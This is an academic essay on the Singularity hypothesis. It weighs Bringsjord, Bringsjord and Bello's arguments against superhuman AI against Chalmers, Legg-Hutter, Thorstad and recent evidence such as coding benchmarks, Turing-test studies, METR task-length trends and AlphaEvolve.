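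These arguments go back to the philosopher J. R. Lucas. Any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has a sentence G it cannot prove, although a person can apparently see that G is true. Lucas concluded that people are not machines. But G is true only if the system is consistent, so a person has to know that the system is consistent before seeing that G is true. *Hyperminds* reports that Panu Raatikainen replied in this way to a later version of the argument, saying that a machine can also derive that G is true and unprovable if the system is consistent. Bringsjord and Zenzen themselves attacked the physicist Roger Penrose's version.

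In his other objection, Chalmers grants that people exceed Turing machines. If people are natural systems, some natural process must give them this power, and he sees no obvious reason why engineers could not use the same process in a machine. AI would then exceed Turing machines too. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello rule this out only by assuming that AI stays at the Turing level.

Bringsjord has an answer that is not in the chapter. As a substance dualist, he believes that a person is not a physical thing. He has argued that people are more powerful than Turing machines but brains are not, so people are not their brains. On this view, the brain contains no source of that extra power for engineers to copy. The answer is coherent, but it makes the case against P1 depend on substance dualism, which Bringsjord acknowledges very few academics accept.

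Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) is the "yes" side of a planned debate book in which Bringsjord was to argue "no". Rapaport points out that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is uncomputable, and that no such argument is as generally accepted as the halting-problem proof. Hypercomputing minds therefore remain possible, but that possibility is a weak basis for reasonable doubt. A believer in 2012 had better reasons for doubting P1, including the long record of failed forecasts in AI and the chance of a catastrophe.

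### What anyone could see in 2012, and since

Evident propositions come mostly from perception, so Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello ask what we perceive that gives us reason to expect human-level machines, and they answer "Nothing." They argue that toddlers converse better than machines and that machines fail at automatic programming, since no machine in 2012 could program an arbitrary function from its specification, even when the function was as simple as those in introductory programming classes.

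A specification states what the answer must be without giving a method for finding it. For the whole-number square root, it might be

f(n) = k, where k² ≤ n < (k + 1)².

A student could write a program that starts with k = 0 and adds 1 to k as long as (k + 1)² ≤ n. For n = 10, the program stops at k = 3 because 4² = 16 is greater than 10, and 9 ≤ 10 < 16 as required. The program is right for every n because k² starts at 0, which is no greater than n, each addition happens only if the new square is also no greater than n, and the program stops only when (k + 1)² exceeds n.

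The word "arbitrary" makes the test impossible to pass. Some functions have a clear specification but no program, such as the function that gives 1 if program number n halts on a blank tape and 0 if it does not. The test would still be impossible if it included only functions that some program can compute. For any program p, define a function that gives 1 for every input if p halts and 0 for every input if p runs forever. This function is constant, so a one-line program computes it. But a machine that always produced the right program would solve the halting problem, because we could give it the specification, run its program once and read whether p halts. No Turing-level programmer can therefore pass, however intelligent it is.

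A fair test would use functions that students can program. Vinge replied that this "sounds like something that is doable with 2012-era computers/software", at least at a level competitive with people. He was clearly right for many simple specifications. If a computer can check whether a proposed answer meets the specification, a crude program can try 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds one that does. This program computes the function, though it may be too slow to be useful.

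Researchers have since run a much harder version of the test. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs and prove that the programs met them. Software then checked the proofs. Few students in an introductory class could do any of these tasks. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, 44 per cent in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean, where proofs usually need more detail.

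The comparison with a toddler is just as out of date, because no toddler could do as well as a recent language model on Turing's test. Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if an interrogator could not tell its typed conversation from a person's. He expected success by 2000, a forecast that the chapter says fell "completely flat". In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then decide which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5, a model from OpenAI, 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human persona, and 36 per cent of the time when it was not. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time, so they were not just guessing. However, five minutes is short, and the persona mattered a great deal.

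Selmer Bringsjord conceded in 1992 that machines would one day pass Turing's test, so the result does not contradict him, but it does remove some of his evidence that minds hypercompute. He had cited as a "brute fact" that Descartes's prophecy still stood. Descartes predicted that machines would never use language as people do, which now looks wrong, and that they would never have reason general enough for all the events of life.

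These results do not make P1 evident in Chisholm's sense, since nobody perceives a future machine. But they do change the answer to Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello's question about which of the things we perceive give us reason to expect one.

### Is P1 probable?

The last grade matters most, because weak rationalism requires only probable premises. Here Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello argue from AI's record, which they date from Aristotle's work on logic more than two thousand years ago. They note that computers already moved information far faster than brains but could not solve problems as well as "a mediocre novice". They conclude that people are highly unlikely to produce AI, but concede that this "isn't much of an argument".

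They do not discuss the arguments that Chalmers gives for P1, although they took P1 from the same paper. His emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.

The first premise rests on biology, since every other organ seems to consist of parts that interact according to laws. The second relies on progress in neuroscience and computing. Some philosophers reject the third because they think an emulation might lack understanding or consciousness, but Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. He considers dualism the most important remaining objection. If something non-physical affects what people do, an emulation of the brain might leave it out.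 He sees little evidence for this but does not regard the question as settled. Bringsjord's deeper disagreement with P1 is over this question, and the chapter would have been stronger if it had argued the point.

The argument from evolution is that a process without foresight produced human-level intelligence, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. In his reply to critics, Chalmers gives this argument a secondary role, partly because of an objection by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, the beings who wonder about it will live on such a planet. The fact that it evolved here is therefore little evidence of how hard it is to produce.

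Neither argument gives much support for a particular date. Chalmers allows roughly the rest of this century for simulating individual brain cells and their connections, another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. On that schedule, P1 would be true but S would be false, because S requires superhuman machines by 2112.

Progress came through machine learning, which Chalmers listed among the possible paths to AI. He doubted that programmers would succeed by writing an intelligent program directly, which is closer to what a logicist hopes to do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluation group METR (2026) estimates the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. For tasks mostly in software, the figure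 was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached as much as 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

Software is unusually easy to practise on and to check, so a broader measure is more informative. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model still fell short on most projects, but it was compared with paid specialists, not with the average person.

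Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello thought P1 unlikely because machines, after so long, still could not match a novice. Machines now match professionals on a large share of paid work, so the same inference from the record now favours the believer. P1 is therefore at least probable, even for someone who gives no weight to emulation or evolution. Establishing P1 beyond reasonable doubt is harder, because a war or a ban could still stop the work, and argument A makes no allowance for defeaters.

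## What would intelligence above the human level be?

Even if P1 is probable, argument A also needs machines that become more intelligent than people. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello admit that their argument from AI's record is weak, and then offer a more principled one about what "more intelligent" means. They write L(M) for the level of intelligence of a machine, or class of machines, M. For the sake of argument they treat people as machines made of carbon. Their reasoning has four steps:

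1. A believer who calls P1, P2 and P3 probable claims to know that machines will probably arrive with L(HI) < L(AI+), that is, with a higher level of intelligence than people.
2. Anyone who knows this must know what the difference in level consists in.
3. No believer has explained what it consists in.
4. Believers are therefore not entitled to the claim, and in making it they believe as fideists do.

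Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello are wrong to think that the claim in step 1 follows deductively once the believer calls the premises probable, because doubts accumulate from one premise to the next. A person can also think something probable without claiming to know that it is. This gap is small, because a believer who gives the premises higher probabilities will usually accept step 1 anyway. The argument depends on steps 2 and 3.

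### Knowing that one mind is stronger than another

Step 2 requires too much. A believer should be able to say what would count as evidence of higher intelligence, such as solving problems that no human expert can solve, but doesn't need to say what inside the machine would produce it. Someone who cannot play chess can learn from the results of a hundred games that one player is stronger than another. They need to know what counts as winning, but not what makes a player strong. People likewise knew that fire was hotter than ice long before physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules.

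Ranking systems by intelligence is easier than saying how much more intelligent one is than another. P2 needs only a ranking that puts some machine above every person. P3 also needs a scale, because AI++ is far above the human level, and Chalmers concedes that the choice of scale matters. Suppose a measure gives four successive machines the scores 2, 4, 8 and 16. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns these into 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the ratio between neighbouring scores, which was always 2, now falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33. The machines and their order are the same, but the scores no longer grow by a constant proportion. Chalmers replies that the argument should use only measures that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence, with the distance from mouse to human as the yardstick. This standard is vague, so the L(M) argument weakens P3 somewhat but hardly affects P2.

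Chalmers also restates the argument without the word "intelligence". He needs only an ability that improves itself and another ability that people care about. The first could be programming, since better programmers can write programs that program better still. The second could be scientific reasoning, if large enough gains in programming bring gains in science. Chalmers says it is an open question whether they would, but asking it does not require a general theory of intelligence. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello do not mention this version, although it is in the paper from which they took argument A.

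### Speed, functions and methods

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello require the believer to describe the difference between people and AI+ as a difference in the functions that each can compute. They reject the reply that superhuman machines would play better chess, score higher on intelligence tests, or solve more cases of the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of "true" and "false" makes a logical formula true. They think such machines would merely be faster.

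Chess is their main example. Its rules on draws make the number of possible games finite. A program could therefore label every finished game as a win, loss or draw and work backwards, choosing at each point the move with the best label for the player whose turn it is. This would produce perfect play, but no real computer could finish the calculation. If aliens landed with hardware fast enough to finish it, the authors would not be much impressed. They also expected that machines would soon coordinate the driving of every vehicle on the planet, and called these machines "just fast processors". In a footnote they add that machines that read everyone's email and prevent crimes may well arrive, but would do nothing fundamentally new.

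Their demand is ambiguous. "Can compute" may refer to what a system could compute if someone gave it the right program and unlimited time and memory. In that case, all general-purpose computers can compute the same things, and so can a person with enough time and paper, because a person can carry out any program by hand. On this reading, the demand makes it impossible by definition for a Turing-level machine to exceed people, even if it settled every open question in mathematics in an afternoon.

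"Can compute" may instead refer to what a system can compute with its present program in a realistic amount of time. On that reading, the believer can easily meet the demand, because AI+ would correctly solve many problems that people answer wrongly or not at all.

The chess example also suggests that functions are the wrong thing to compare. Imagine other aliens who play perfect chess on hardware no faster than ours, because they have discovered a short method. They compute the same function as the aliens with the fast hardware, but their method makes them much more impressive.

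### Two accounts that the chapter overlooked

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello report that they "scoured the writings of pro-S thinkers" and found no account of how intelligence above the human level would differ from human intelligence. Their own reference list includes an essay that gives one, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), in which Vinge calls a mind that is equivalent to a human one but runs much faster "weak superhumanity". In his printed reply to their paper, Vinge agrees that the software of 2012 would not become superhuman by running faster, but he asks the reader to imagine speeding up a program that has already passed Turing's test. He thinks it is hard to accept that a computer could run a mind equal to a person's at all, but that the faster version is easy to define once this is accepted.

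Vinge calls this superhumanity "weak" because he expects superhuman intelligence to involve much more than speed. His 1993 essay gives the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might live through a thousand years without reaching one human insight, since speed multiplies whatever ability is already there.

Chalmers also distinguishes speed from intelligence, as the chapter notes with approval, but he thinks speed and numbers alone might produce something close to AI++. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so doing even one genius's share of the work in a second would mean working about 158 million times faster. Whether such a being would be more intelligent than people or only faster is, for Chalmers, a matter of definition, though the choice of word would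 make little difference to anyone who had to compete with it.

The other account is a formula. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment μ in a very large class. The terms are as follows:

- The agent π is a rule for choosing the next action, given everything the agent has observed so far.
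- An environment μ is anything a computer could simulate that responds to actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so it is small for simple environments.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

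Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.4 in the simpler environment and 0.9 in the other scores 0.4/8 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.078. An agent that earns 0.8 and 0.1 scores 0.8/8 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.103, so it counts as more intelligent. If the weights were equal, the first agent would score higher.

The weights therefore need a defence, and Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that appeal. The formula is also more a definition than a usable test, because no program can compute K for every environment and so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score.

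It is still an answer to the question about L(M). *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter's shorter paper on the same measure, connects it to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proved optimal. No Turing machine can implement AIXI, so although the measure ranks Turing-level agents against one another, its highest score belongs to an agent beyond that level.

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello could also have found this work through Chalmers, who recommends Shane Legg's 2008 writing on measuring machine intelligence in a footnote. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that Legg's doctoral thesis, also from 2008, discussed at length what intelligence well beyond the human maximum could mean. Step 3 of the L(M) argument was therefore false in 2012, unless only a difference in computable functions counts as an explanation.

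### "Just fast processors"

A result from May 2025 shows how poorly this label can fit. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the school method of multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 4³ = 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes 49. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an AI system of the same name that found a method that takes 48 and works even when the entries are complex numbers.

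The new method and the school method both compute the product of two matrices, so by the chapter's standard the new one adds nothing. That is a strange conclusion, given that specialists had worked on the problem for decades. The new method needs fewer multiplications on any hardware, so faster hardware does not explain the improvement either.

Bringsjord might reply that AlphaEvolve was itself a fast processor. A simple procedure can find such methods, just as one can find perfect chess moves. It lists every possible method, shortest first, and checks each one until it finds a correct one with fewer multiplications. But this procedure would also find Strassen's method, and nobody thinks less of Strassen for that. It is also too slow to use, so AlphaEvolve searched more selectively. Language models proposed changes to programs, an automatic test scored the results, and the best programs became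 the starting point for further changes. The result is evidence of superhuman ability on one narrow problem, whereas AI+ has to exceed the most intelligent human in general.

In a later interview, Mind Matters News' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), Selmer Bringsjord distinguishes "shallow" AI from "real" AI. Shallow AI includes any system with a trace of intelligence, even at the level of an insect. Real AI is at the human level or above, and he defines it as an artefact that matches or perhaps exceeds what people do when they use their intellectual skills. This definition concerns performance and does not mention computable functions. He and his co-authors had refused to accept this kind of account of superhuman intelligence from believers in the Singularity.

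Bringsjord also named tasks that machines could not do. One was writing a coherent 500-word story from a single opening sentence. Another was saying how many apples to add to Ryan's three and Jonathan's five to reach the seventh prime number, and explaining why. (The seventh prime is 17, so the answer is nine.) Current language models do both easily. He also said that machines had never made meaningful contributions to mathematics alongside people, which is no longer true.

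His preferred standard for creativity is the Lovelace test, which he devised with Bello and David Ferrucci. A machine passes if it produces something remarkable that earlier work did not anticipate, and if people who know every detail of its design cannot explain how it did so. Bringsjord doubted that any machine would pass with a full-length novel or a result at the frontier of mathematics or logic. AlphaEvolve's method might meet the first condition, though it saves only one multiplication over Strassen's. On the second condition, he says that engineers do know how a trained system works, because they set up the learning and chose the data. But knowing those things is not enough to explain everything the system produces, just as a teacher who chose the syllabus cannot explain every idea a student later has.

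### Can a machine create one of a higher level?

In the same interview, Bringsjord calls the Singularity a "mathematical impossibility", a much stronger claim than the chapter's. His reason is the main argument of the companion paper to which Chalmers replied. According to this argument, Turing-level machines can never create machines beyond that level, so a sequence that begins with ordinary AI can never reach AI++. At least one premise of the argument for superintelligence must therefore be false.

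The mathematical part is correct if "create" means "write a program for". If one Turing machine writes a program for another, a universal Turing machine, which can run any program it receives, could run the first machine's program and then the new one. The new machine therefore computes nothing beyond the Turing level, and repeating the process a million times does not change this.

Chalmers first replies that intelligence does not depend only on computational class. If people are at the Turing level, so are mice, apes and Einstein, an enormous range. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is close to the top of it, so AI+ and AI++ could both fit above Einstein without going beyond Turing machines. This reply refutes the claim of impossibility, and it also fits ordinary engineering. In the interview, Bringsjord recalls that Deep Blue's engineers took advice on protecting the king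 from the chess master Joel Benjamin. He tells the story to show that the machine was not creative, but it went on to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its makers had built a better chess player than themselves without leaving the Turing level.

Chalmers also questions the restriction on what a machine can create. The theorem covers a machine that has only its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, an AI that could observe and manipulate them might direct the assembly of a machine that uses them. Similarly, an ordinary program cannot generate truly random numbers, but it can send a factory instructions for building a box with a radioactive source and a detector, which will supply them. Nobody has found a natural process that hypercomputes, so this is speculative. Belief in the Singularity does not depend on it,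 though, because the range of intelligence possible within the Turing level is enough.

### Would the improvement continue?

P2 and P3 are both true by default if AI never arrives, so the scenario of hypercomputing minds cannot count against them. They still need positive support, and the useful test is to suppose that AI does arrive. Chalmers defends P2 by arguing that human-level AI will either come from an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems, or soon help people find one. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible. Neither is brain emulation, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a cleverer brain. Machine learning is different, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Most recent progress in AI has come from machine learning, which makes P2 easier to accept than it was in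 2012.

Argument A adds that AI itself will create AI+. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini models, is a small example of AI helping to improve AI. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a routine used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. But it improved only one part of the process, and people chose the task and decided how to score the answers. The example also doesn't show how much each improvement helps with the next, which is what matters for P3.

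Chalmers defends P3 with a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations produce a hundredfold increase, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. But returns may diminish. If the gains are 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and keep halving, the total never exceeds about 21 per cent, so AI+ would arrive but never lead to AI++. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. His main evidence against them is that Alan Turing, with only slightly more design ability than an average person, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

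Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds this evidence far too thin. It concerns one moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. And the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person may not have been small. These criticisms are sound and leave the proportionality thesis with little direct support.

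Thorstad adds reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find. For example, US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Energy, materials and the laws of physics limit growth too. Thorstad also cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

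The evidence from games is weaker than it looks, because chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. In the Elo system, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invites believers to produce another measure that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's estimates of the length of task that AI can complete are now a good candidate, since they double every few months. They do not refute him, because the money and computing power behind AI have also grown very quickly, and he denies only that such growth will last.

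His point about ideas has a similar limit. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept improving at the same rate because companies spent far more on research. AI systems that do research could greatly increase the amount of research done, at least until some other resource ran short.

Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than S. He disputes sustained, accelerating growth that quickly leaves people far behind, whereas S allows AI++ to arrive as late as 2112. If AI+ arrives in 2030 and a hundredfold increase is enough for AI++, growth of about 6 per cent a year would meet that deadline. That is much slower than an explosion, but it would have to continue for more than eighty years, and neither Chalmers's example nor the recent record shows that it would.
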